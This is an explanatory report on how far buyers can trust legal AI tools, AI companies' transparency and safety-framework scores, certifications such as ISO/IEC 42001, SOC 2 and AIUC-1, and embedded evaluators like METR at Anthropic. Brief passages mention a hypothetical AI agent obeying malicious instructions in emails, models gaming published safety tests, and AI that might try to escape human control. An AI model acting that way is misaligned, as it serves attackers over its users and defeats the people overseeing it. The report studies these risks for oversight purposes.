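The two largest sellers did much worse in a Stanford test of a harder task. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested their tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the American states. Both companies sell AI tools for surveying state laws in this way, and Westlaw advertises that its tool can "save hours or even days". Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%, while answering "yes" to everything would have scored 50%. Westlaw's tool found 91% of existing laws, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. Lexis+ AI answered "yes" less often and missed 71% of the laws. A lawyer could act on a nonexistent law after a wrong "yes", or break a real law that the tool missed.

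Afane and colleagues also tested a rival tool that some of them had helped to build, which scored 83%. They corrected that score to 92% after finding that their answer key, a survey by the US Department of Labor, had missed some laws. They did not make the same corrections for the commercial tools, which may therefore have lost marks for correct answers. Those corrections could have added at most about nine points to either tool's score, so both would still have been well behind. Westlaw's tool also accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut the background information. Surveys of all 50 states are unusually difficult, and every participant in the Vals AI study struggled with the one in that study, so these scores probably understate how well the commercial tools handle ordinary research.

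Neither newer test measured how often Lexis+ AI or Westlaw cites a real case that doesn't support the answer. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender told interviewers that both companies' tools "often" did this. The defender described asking whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity and getting a plausible answer that cited a case which did not say what the tool claimed. One lawyer's experience can't establish a rate, but the error is the same kind as in the *Lopez* answer, more than a year later. In October 2026, *Commit or Abstain?* still cited the 2024 rates of 17% to 33% for commercial tools.

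The same paper reports that citation hallucinations did not fall consistently across eight generations of ChatGPT models. GPT-5.1, which newer models have since replaced, invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. The paper also cites a public tracker of court matters involving AI hallucinations, which had reached 2,203 entries, 1,264 of them from 2026. These counts show that the problem is widespread, but they don't show that the tools have become less accurate, because more people now use AI to write court filings. Afane and colleagues note that most of the cases reported by the time they wrote involved consumer chatbots. But in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

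### What the sellers say now

LexisNexis has mostly replaced its original promise. Wellen's article is now titled *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Trustworthy Linked Legal Citations*, and "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" has become "validated legal citations". The company's June 2024 article about the Stanford study now describes the product's launch promise as "authority-backed" citations, though LawNext quoted the wording as "hallucination-free" at the time. The old phrase still appears twice further down, so someone probably edited the article later and missed those places. The phrase also remains on a LexisNexis sign-on page.

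In May 2025, LexisNexis described its citations as "real, verifiable, and linked to primary legal sources". This is a better claim because it means that the cited cases exist and lawyers can follow links to read them, without suggesting that the answer is right. The promise in Wellen's revised article that linked citations are "verified and reliable" is less careful, because a lawyer could reasonably take "reliable" to mean that the case supports the answer. The company's British guide, *Fact-checking AI*, explains the user's role more clearly by telling lawyers to open the cited authorities and check them.

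Thomson Reuters now promotes independent testing. In *Benchmarking and evaluating AI solutions in legal work*, it tells buyers that side-by-side comparisons help them choose, and cites an earlier Vals AI study that included its CoCounsel assistant. That study covered tasks such as summarising documents and extracting data from them, but not legal research, the task for which Thomson Reuters had said it avoided hallucinations.

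## How much technical detail do AI companies publish, and does it help business readers?

Thomson Reuters was not unusual in giving an accuracy figure that its customers could not check. Several research groups have tried to measure how common such omissions are by scoring what AI companies publish. In the best-known exercise, 13 companies averaged 41 out of 100 in December 2025. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses, which suggests that business customers get the detail they ask for, but there are other plausible explanations.

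### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies that develop foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products run on. The scores are based on 100 yes-or-no questions about each company and its flagship model. Of these, 34 concern what went into the model, such as training data, computing power and money. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its tests and safeguards, and 36 concern what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules.

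A company earns a point for publishing the information, whatever it shows. The company can therefore earn the same point whether its model does well or badly in a safety test.

The researchers asked 23 companies to report on themselves, and seven did. For six others, including Anthropic, the researchers wrote the reports from public documents, with help from an AI agent. Two people scored every answer independently and agreed 89% of the time. The companies then had a week to respond to their draft scores.

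| Company | Main customers | Total out of 100 | Risks | Safeguards in the model | Safeguards for customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Businesses | 95 | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Writer | Businesses | 72 | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | Businesses | 66 | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| Anthropic | Both | 46 | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Google | Both | 41 | 20% | 40% | 100% |
| Amazon | Businesses | 39 | 40% | 60% | 100% |
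| OpenAI | Both | 35 | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| DeepSeek | Both | 32 | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Meta | Consumers | 31 | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| Alibaba | Both | 26 | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Mistral | Both | 18 | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| Midjourney | Consumers | 14 | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| xAI | Both | 14 | 0% | 0% | 40% |

The average fell 17 points from 58 in 2024, but that overstates how much companies changed. The researchers wrote 55 new questions, made some of the old ones stricter, and scored a different set of companies. Among the nine companies scored in both years, the average fell by only five or six points. Mistral lost 37 points and Meta 29, while IBM gained 31 and Writer 16.

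Some companies stopped publishing some information. OpenAI named Microsoft as the supplier of its computing power in 2024 but not in 2025, and Meta released no technical report for its Llama 4 model. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports to the project also fell from 74% to 30% in a year, according to the results page of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

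The December 2025 edition still appears to be the latest. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026) is the journal version of the same paper, not a new round of scores.

Companies published much more about what their models can do than about their risks. Twelve of the 13 released capability test results, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results at launch. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI reported how well their safeguards worked. Wan and colleagues suggest that capability results help sell a model, whereas risk results could help someone sue its developer.

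### Why companies that sell to businesses score higher

The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points. The seven that sell to both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two consumer companies averaged 23. Wan and colleagues sorted the companies by whether they offered a mobile app, direct access for programmers, or both, which puts Anthropic in the mixed group even though businesses provide much of its revenue. The gap would still be large if Anthropic were moved to the business group, which would then average 64 points to the mixed group's 28.

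Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers give AI companies a reason to disclose more. A company that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it wants to know about the training data, the tests and the available safeguards. IBM advertises its Granite models partly by contrasting them with rivals "trained on pirated data".

Customer demand doesn't seem to be the main cause, because the business-focused companies don't lead most clearly on the subjects that matter most to customers. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also got full marks for describing the safeguards available to customers. On risks and on safeguards built into the model, Anthropic and OpenAI matched or beat every business-focused company except IBM.

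Business-focused companies lead mainly because of the questions on what went into the model, where they earned about five times as many points as the others. Some of that information is useful to buyers. For example, a company worried about copyright claims needs to know where the training data came from. IBM and Writer also disclosed how much water training used, but probably few buyers would choose a model on that basis.

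*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the opposite pattern. It looked for public answers to eight safety questions about each of 30 widely used AI agents. It found no answer to 66% of the questions for agents that automate business tasks, compared with 44% for chat agents.

Sellers of business agents mostly described safety in terms of compliance and data security. HubSpot, for example, had an outside firm try to break into its agent product but did not publish the method or results. One company declined to take part in the Transparency Index because it considered this kind of transparency inappropriate for a business that sells to other businesses.

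The two studies are consistent because they cover different kinds of seller. The chat agents include products from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which publish system cards for their own models. Many sellers of business agents build on those companies' models. A business that buys one of these agents needs to know how the finished product behaves, but the seller may have published much less than the model's developer.

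Companies that put more effort into the Transparency Index also scored higher. All four business-focused companies wrote their own reports, where they could disclose previously unpublished information. The seven companies that wrote reports averaged 54 points, compared with 25 for the six that didn't. But Google, Meta and OpenAI were among the seven and averaged only 36, so writing a report explains little of the business-focused companies' lead. Effort may explain more. IBM modelled nearly every answer on the researchers' examples, and AI21 Labs gained 19 points after it saw its draft score.

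Developers of less expensive models may also have less to hide. IBM said its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million, and Writer said its model cost $7 million to $8 million, far less than frontier developers spend on their largest models. Wan and colleagues note that developers were most secretive about computing power for the models thought to use the most of it. This could explain why Amazon, which sells to businesses but also competes with the largest developers, scored below Anthropic and Google. But only IBM and Writer disclosed what their models cost, so nobody can properly test this explanation on all 13 companies.

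Whether a company releases its models openly explains less of the difference in scores. IBM and AI21 Labs let anyone download their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, but so do Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, which averaged 30 points.

Four companies are too few to separate these causes, especially when Amazon scored so differently from the other three. When announcing the results, Stanford University (2025) attributed the differences mainly to how much each company chose to prioritise transparency, rather than industry-wide incentives. Customer demand probably makes disclosure more worthwhile for a company like IBM, which has relatively little to lose by it, but that demand has not been strong enough to make the largest developers do the same.

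### Scores for safety promises

Two other studies scored companies on their safety promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, rates 12 safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, measures and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "may consider".

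The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since AI companies have had only a few years to develop practices that took other industries decades. But a framework that combined the best existing answer on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could improve a lot just by copying each other. All 12 companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without saying how they would measure severity.

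SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third with 24%. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasoning for every score. Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026, so its score is out of date.

The other study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), covers promises that companies made from 2023 onwards on subjects such as testing, security and public reporting. The researchers turned eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched 16 companies' documents for evidence published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 76% of the time. That rate is lower than the Transparency Index's, partly because the promises were so vague.

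The average score was 53%, ranging from 83% for OpenAI to 13% for Apple. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting model weights from theft. Scores were highest for labelling AI-generated images and sound, but eight of the companies got full marks automatically because they made no models that produce either.

| Company | Transparency Index | Safety framework | White House commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
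| IBM | 95 | – | 53% |
| Anthropic | 46 | 34% | 80% |
| Google | 41 | 20% | 77% |
| Amazon | 39 | 18% | 67% |
| OpenAI | 35 | 33% | 83% |
| Meta | 31 | 21% | 67% |
| xAI | 14 | 16% | – |
| Microsoft | – | 18% | 73% |
| Nvidia | – | 16% | 50% |
| Cohere | – | 8% | 43% |

IBM scored 60 points higher than OpenAI on the Transparency Index but 30 percentage points lower on the White House commitments. About a third of the index covers what went into the model, where IBM scored all 34 points and OpenAI scored at most three. The White House indicators focus more on testing for dangerous abilities and sharing information about risks, which OpenAI does more publicly than IBM.

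### What the documents can't show

A company may do more than it publishes. Wang and colleagues point out that most of the White House commitments did not require companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept a promise and still scored zero. The researchers also gave credit for helpful steps even if a company did other things that worked against them. Meta, for example, earned a point for protecting children because it works with child protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

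Scores for written promises also don't measure whether the promises are adequate. A company can earn high marks for setting a clear limit on dangerous capabilities even if the limit is too high to prevent harm. SaferAI's researchers gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, but AI Lab Watch, which considers evidence beyond the frameworks, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

xAI provides a clear example of a promise that a company did not keep. Its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card. A business considering the model at that point could not look up how xAI had tested it or what it had found. In August xAI published the final version of its framework, which no longer included the specific capability limits in the draft. Grok 4's results on cybersecurity tests had exceeded those limits.

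A low score can also mean that the researchers missed something. For the six companies that did not write their own reports, the AI agent found more information than the researchers did on an average of 13 of the 100 questions, and less on eight. Across all 13 companies, scores rose by nearly 10 points on average between the first draft and the final version, mostly because companies corrected, clarified or added to their answers.

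### Reasons for withholding detail

Companies most often say they withhold details to protect trade secrets. Anthropic gave this reason, in the same words, for 27 of the 100 questions. Google argued more specifically that competitors could use the amount of computing power used in training, combined with details of the model's design and data, to help work out its methods. This is a strong reason to keep training methods private, particularly for a company that has spent billions of dollars developing them. But it doesn't justify withholding failure rates nearly as well, because figures such as how often a model leaks personal data are embarrassing but don't show competitors how to build the model.

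Companies have a good security reason not to publish exactly how their defences work. An attacker would benefit from knowing which employees can access a model's weights and how the company monitors them. But a company can say that it limits access and monitors employees without explaining how to avoid the monitoring. By 2025, eight of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index, including Anthropic and Google, had described some of their protections against theft. Google also says that details of its training data could help attackers plant harmful material in it. That is a reasonable argument against naming every website it uses, but a much weaker one against describing the main kinds of data.

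The risk of misuse matters most when deciding whether to publish the content of certain tests. To earn full marks on risks in the Transparency Index, a company must publish the code and prompts outsiders need to repeat its risk tests, and only IBM did. Prompts that test whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon could themselves be dangerous. Publishing them would also make the test less useful, because later models might learn the questions in training. A company can still publish the result, the pass mark and the name of whoever ran the test, and let a trusted outsider inspect the rest.

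Fear of lawsuits explains much of why AI companies withhold technical detail, but it only partly justifies withholding it. Wan and colleagues think that copyright cases discourage developers from describing their training data. Withholding this information makes sense for the developer, but a customer may need it because the customer could face a claim too. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework. This should make companies keep their promises, but it could also lead them to promise less.

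Publishing in layers addresses companies' fair objection that most readers have little time. Preparing the detail also takes work, and one company declined to take part in the index because its team was too busy. A small supplier may reasonably object to this work, although two start-ups, Writer and AI21 Labs, took part and came second and third.

### Whether more detail helps buyers

Extra detail can earn a company points without telling a buyer much. In its report for the index, IBM published seven risk scores for one of its Granite models. The model scored 0.87 on deception and 0.81 on leaking personal information, where higher is better. A buyer can see that the model does worse on leaks, but not how many leaks to expect when it handles 10,000 customer emails, or whether 0.81 is good enough.

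Other details are easy to understand and immediately useful. Wan and colleagues found that Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI did not publish a clear policy on how they number, update and retire versions of their models. A business that tests a model in March needs to know whether it will still be using the same model in June. Several companies, including Amazon, Google and Meta, did not explain in their privacy policies whether they remove a user's data from training data when the user asks them to delete it. A privacy officer would be able to act on that information without technical training.

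Each of these questions is worth one point in the index, the same as the question about water, so the total is a poor guide for buyers. But the researchers also publish the full report on each company, where a buyer can look up the few answers that affect its decision.

Buyers also have to find the information. The researchers searched for weeks and still missed things that were public, so a procurement officer with only an afternoon would presumably miss more. AI agents can help, as one did in this study, but it also returned irrelevant material that looked relevant, and telling the difference took expertise. A company can save its customers much of this work by answering standard questions in one place.

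Large buyers can set their own questions about a model's documentation. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, includes 21 documentation questions based on the requirements of the EU's AI Act. The researchers scored 39 models, which averaged 27 out of 42 points and ranged from 18 to 38. Apertus 70B, a Swiss model designed with the Act in mind, scored highest.

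Some downloadable models from Google, Meta and OpenAI scored 31 out of 42, or 74%, although the same companies had scored between 31% and 41% on the Transparency Index. The index used different questions and assessed each company's flagship model instead. Buyers therefore can't assume that a company that documents one model well has done the same for the model they want to buy.

A system card of several hundred pages might make a director trust a company more, even if the director never opens it. That helps the seller, but it helps the buyer only if the company deserves the trust. Researchers could test whether detail helps buyers by showing them different amounts of it about suppliers whose real failure rates the researchers already know. Useful detail should raise trust in suppliers with low failure rates and lower it in those with high ones. If more detail raised trust in both groups equally,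 it would have made buyers more confident without making them better at choosing.

Disclosure can also help customers who never read it, if it makes companies behave better. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites research on British companies that cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 8%, relative to similar companies elsewhere in Europe, after they had to start reporting them. Public scoring may have a similar effect on AI companies, or at least on what they publish. In 2024, companies released new information on an average of nearly 17 of the Transparency Index's 100 questions.

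The comparison with emissions is limited because AI companies have no common unit for risk like the tonne of carbon dioxide. Saeri and colleagues studied public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies, most of which use AI more than they develop it. Among the 100 largest, 32% did not acknowledge any AI risk. Of the 13 in that group that develop general-purpose models, 11 mentioned discrimination, but only two mentioned that AI systems might act against human goals.

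The researchers had also planned to match each safeguard to the risk it was meant to reduce. They could not do so because, although 71 of the 100 largest companies reported at least one safeguard, few described theirs in enough detail. Saeri and colleagues recommend that companies list the AI risks they face and say which safeguards address each one. This list could be much shorter than a system card, and buyers could use it to see which risks the supplier had left for them to handle.

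## What do certificates and outside audits prove?

A company's list of its AI risks and safeguards is only its own account, so buyers often ask for a certificate or an outside audit as well. These may check something much narrower than the buyer supposes. ISO/IEC 42001, the AI certificate that sellers mention most, shows that a company has an orderly way of managing AI, but a company can hold it and still sell a product that often fails. Evaluators who work inside a frontier developer can see much more, but the most detailed evaluations so far concern catastrophic risk, and the developer can keep some of the evidence from the public.

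### How ISO/IEC 42001 certification works

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, duties and routines an organisation uses to set goals, work towards them and check the results. Many companies already knew the procedure from similar ISO standards for quality and information security.

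The company first defines the scope of the system, meaning the products, offices and activities it covers. Next, it assesses the risks of the AI within that scope, including possible effects on individuals and society, and decides how to deal with each risk. An annex to the standard lists 38 controls, on matters such as data quality and what the company tells users. In a statement of applicability, the company lists the controls it uses and explains why it left out any others. It also has to audit itself regularly and have senior managers review the results.

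ISO does not issue certificates, so the company hires a certification body, ideally one approved by a national accreditor such as UKAS in Britain. The auditors first read the documents to see whether the company is ready. They then interview staff and examine a sample of records to check whether people do what the documents describe. The company has to fix any serious gaps they find before it can get the certificate. The certificate lasts three years. During that time the auditors return at least once a year for a shorter surveillance audit of part of the system, and the company needs a new full audit to renew.

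This procedure could have helped the fictional software company whose AI agent paid invoices. An auditor who asked to see the human approval step listed in the company's risk register would have discovered that nobody had built it.

Once the company had built the step, however, the auditor could have approved the system even if the agent still obeyed 3% of malicious emails. The standard sets no maximum failure rate. The auditor would normally check that the company had tested the agent, without repeating the tests. Managers may even accept a risk, as long as they follow their own procedure and record the decision.

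Under the international rules for certification bodies, a company may not put a management system mark on a product, or use it in any other way that suggests the product itself is certified. Advertising "ISO-certified AI" on a sales page therefore overstates what the audit covered.

### An announcement and its scope

In November 2024, Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services, announced that it was the first major cloud provider with accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certification. The announcement lists four services: Bedrock, through which customers use AI models from several developers; Q Business, an assistant for employees; Textract, which extracts text from scanned documents; and Transcribe, which turns speech into text. Naming them was good practice because customers could see whether the certificate covered what they were buying. For example, Rekognition, Amazon's image analysis service,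 was not on the list.

Amazon's Bedrock offers models from Anthropic, Meta and others, but the certificate covers how Amazon manages the service. Amazon's auditors did not certify how Meta chose the training data for its Llama models, so a customer with questions about that data would need evidence from Meta.

The announcement doesn't include error rates either, because the audit wasn't designed to measure them. In principle, Transcribe could get one word in ten wrong and remain certified, as long as Amazon had properly assessed, recorded and monitored the problem. A hospital wanting to use Transcribe for doctors' notes would still have to test it on recordings of its own doctors.

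### SOC 2 reports and AIUC-1

Security staff have been familiar with SOC 2 reports for much longer. Under rules from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, an accounting firm examines a company's controls over security. The company can add controls over availability, confidentiality, privacy and correct data processing. The company's managers describe the system, and the accountants give an opinion on the controls.

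A Type 1 report covers whether the company had suitably designed controls on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, the accountants also test whether the controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. Type 2 is much stronger evidence, since a company could write a good procedure for removing former employees' access just before the date of a Type 1 report and then never follow it.

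A SOC 2 audit produces an accountants' opinion rather than a certificate, although companies often call themselves "SOC 2 certified". The accountants can qualify their opinion if they find serious problems. A Type 2 report also lists the accountants' tests and the exceptions they found. Companies usually share the full report only under a confidentiality agreement, so someone who sees only a website badge can't tell whether the opinion was clean.

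The full report may also list precautions that customers must take themselves, such as closing the accounts of their own former staff. Most of the tests cover access to systems, changes to software and responses to security incidents. These matter a great deal to a customer who mainly worries about stolen data. But every control in the report could work perfectly while an AI agent obeyed a malicious instruction in an email, because the agent would be using access that the company had properly given it.

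AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents introduced in 2025, is meant to fill this gap. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. An accredited auditor checks the seller's controls, and testers check the agent itself for hallucinations, harmful answers, misuse of software tools and vulnerability to attacks. The certificate lasts a year, but the seller must repeat the technical tests at least every three months to keep it. This schedule suits AI agents better than annual testing because sellers often change the underlying model.

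The organisation behind the standard, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, also works on insurance against the failures of AI agents. An insurer has reason to want accurate tests because it loses money if it underestimates how often agents fail. But the organisation also benefits when more sellers adopt its standard, and a standard that most sellers failed would probably attract few of them.

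AIUC-1 comes closer than ISO/IEC 42001 or SOC 2 to showing whether a product works. But the certificate records only a pass, so a customer cannot tell from it whether an agent barely qualified or did very well. The customer should ask for the figures behind the pass, as it would with a developer's own tests.

### Whether labels raise trust

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed another 302 about AI in low-stakes and high-stakes situations. Certification labels significantly increased people's trust in the AI and their willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. The interviews suggested that labels could ease concerns about privacy and data protection more readily than concerns about how well the AI performed. This distinction roughly matches what certificates such as ISO/IEC 42001 can support.

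Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024) found a weaker effect in *In Seal We Trust?*, a preregistered online experiment. Seals generally did not change participants' trust in an AI system, but trust rose among those who trusted the organisation that issued the seal. Participants most wanted seals showing that someone had verified the system, but they understood these seals least. People may therefore assume a seal means what they want it to mean.

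Neither study shows how corporate buyers respond. A bank's security staff probably know the difference between a SOC 2 report and a product test, but the executive who reads their summary may not. The experiments also can't show whether people trusted the right systems. A label is the same for every company that holds it, so it can't help a buyer choose between two certified suppliers, even if it raises trust in both.

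TRUSTe's privacy seal, an older type of certification, was a poor guide to which websites could be trusted. TRUSTe certified websites' privacy practices, and the sites displayed its seal to reassure visitors. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011), the economist Benjamin Edelman compared sites with and without the seal and found that the certified ones were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy. Dishonest sites had the most to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe's requirements were too weak to keep them out.

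TRUSTe had also promised to recheck every certified site each year. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, alleged that TRUSTe had skipped this check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. The company settled. Certifiers of AI management systems face more outside oversight, because accreditors inspect those that seek accreditation. But buyers still have to assume that the yearly audits are thorough.

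### How HireVue used its audit

HireVue sells software that employers use to interview and assess job applicants. For several years, critics objected to its use of AI to analyse applicants' faces in recorded interviews. In January 2021, the company announced that it had stopped using facial analysis in new assessments. The announcement also publicised a December 2020 outside audit by O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing, a firm founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. HireVue quoted the auditors' conclusion that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues".

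Alex Engler, then a researcher at the Brookings Institution, wrote in Fast Company that the audit didn't support such a broad conclusion. The auditors had examined one use, a ready-made assessment for people early in their careers. They had not examined facial analysis, which had attracted most of the criticism, or the assessments HireVue built to predict how well someone would do in a particular job. An employer that used one of those custom assessments could easily have thought the audit covered it.

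The words HireVue quoted came from a real audit by a respected firm, but they were misleading because "the assessments" referred to a small part of what HireVue sold. A more accurate sentence would have named the assessment and said the auditors had not studied facial analysis or custom products. HireVue chose what to submit and how to publicise the result, so the auditors had little control over the impression customers got.

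### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Some evaluators now get much deeper access than a certifier does. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive access similar to an employee's. METR is a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. Anthropic considers some of its safety evidence too sensitive to publish, so it lets outsiders study the evidence and publish their conclusions.

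Neely (2026), an AI governance adviser and former lawyer, summarises the terms in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*. Six METR employees have access to Anthropic's equipment, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require METR to remove information, but only in categories set beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified. Neely points out that Anthropic still decides what falls into those categories.

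METR had less freedom in a pilot with several companies earlier in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that any company could withdraw partway through for any reason. Companies could also redact any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. But the companies had no right to approve the final text. METR sent them a draft a week before publication to notify them, and made minor corrections.

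Two documents that METR published on November 5 show what such access can produce. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they held about fifteen interviews with employees and studied internal data, such as figures on computing power and AI use. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. An outsider could not have made this estimate nearly as well from system cards.

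Readers can't check much of the reasoning, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The work began in August, before the October announcement, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. That right is broader than the set categories Neely describes, so later assessments may contain more evidence.

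In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold for risks from AI that speeds up AI development. Someone who read only Anthropic's report would not have known that well-informed outsiders disagreed on this point.

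Whether METR is independent enough is disputed. It relies on donations, which it refuses from employees of frontier developers, and has not accepted money from AI companies, although they give it substantial free use of their models. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small, has close social ties to people at AI companies and has only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. METR itself disclosed the social ties, and that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff.

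Gyges made this criticism in September, a month before Anthropic announced the terms. METR's right to publish without approval answers part of it, but not the point about authority. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal powers. METR can tell the public about a problem, and Anthropic can ignore its advice or end the arrangement. Bad publicity could still hurt a company that sells partly on its reputation for safety.

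In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, says it is too early to talk of "auditing" and "verifying". An accountant can compare a company's accounts with established rules, but no comparable rules exist for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. A model may also do well on a published test only because its training taught it to game such tests. Cotra argues that researchers can't develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgement, so they need to see the evidence. Much of the evidence they would need was redacted from METR's November assessment.

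EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Hugging Face is itself in early discussions with Anthropic about evaluation. Anthropic's plan to use several evaluators is useful because, if two groups with the same access reached different conclusions, outsiders could at least see how much depended on judgement.

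METR's findings don't show whether Claude will leak a bank's files, because METR did not set out to study that. A sales team could still tell the bank that "independent experts have audited our models" and repeat HireVue's mistake. METR has tried to prevent this kind of misunderstanding before. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* states that METR had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

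### Accenture and the White House accord

Anthropic has also chosen a business, Accenture, to evaluate it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes how Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test models and their safeguards and assess whether models follow human intentions. These tests could be closer to customers' concerns than METR's work, because Accenture helps many companies adopt AI. Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) reports that each company committed at least $1 billion over five years and Accenture's shares rose 7% after the announcement.

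The money creates a conflict of interest. Anthropic's own criteria for independence rule out evaluators who depend financially on the company they evaluate. Accenture as a whole probably doesn't depend on Anthropic. Even if Anthropic's entire $1 billion went to Accenture, that would be $200 million a year, and Accenture's annual revenue is about $70 billion. But Faculty is much smaller, and its managers could have far more to lose if Anthropic disliked their findings. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has little reason to want customers to think the models are unsafe.

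Anthropic acknowledges part of the problem. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company said that pooled or government funding would be better than Anthropic paying the evaluator. It also said that nobody has yet agreed what information embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings.

More developers will soon have outside auditors under the White House accord. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines for the six signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. By December 31, 2026, each is due to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to have an independent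 board committee meet to review compliance.

A company can meet the December deadline for auditors by signing a contract. The minimum standards are due a month later, so auditors may at first have little to measure the company against. The audits have no completion deadline. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the voluntary pledges legal force. Amazon and Microsoft, which sell AI to many businesses, are not among the six companies.

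| Form of assurance | Who pays | Who sets the scope | Who may publish | What the outsider examines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company | The company, subject to the certifier's review | The company, which normally keeps the audit report private | How the company manages AI |
| SOC 2 | The company | The company | The company, usually under a confidentiality agreement | Security and related controls |
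| AIUC-1 | The seller | The standard, for an agent the seller chooses | The seller | Controls and the agent's behaviour |
| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors, with free model use from Anthropic | METR, within the access Anthropic allows | METR, after any redactions | Internal evidence about severe risks |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic and Accenture | Anthropic and Accenture | No agreed standard | Models and safeguards |
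| White House accord | Each company, presumably | Not set in the deadlines | Not set in the deadlines | Not set in the deadlines |

Companies normally pay for their own audits, and this doesn't make the audits worthless. They also pay the accountants who audit their financial accounts. But those accountants need a licence, follow detailed standards and can be sued for carelessness, so they have reasons to refuse a client's demands. AI evaluation has few such safeguards so far. A developer that disliked one auditor's methods could look for a more lenient one, and customers would have no common standard to help them notice the difference.

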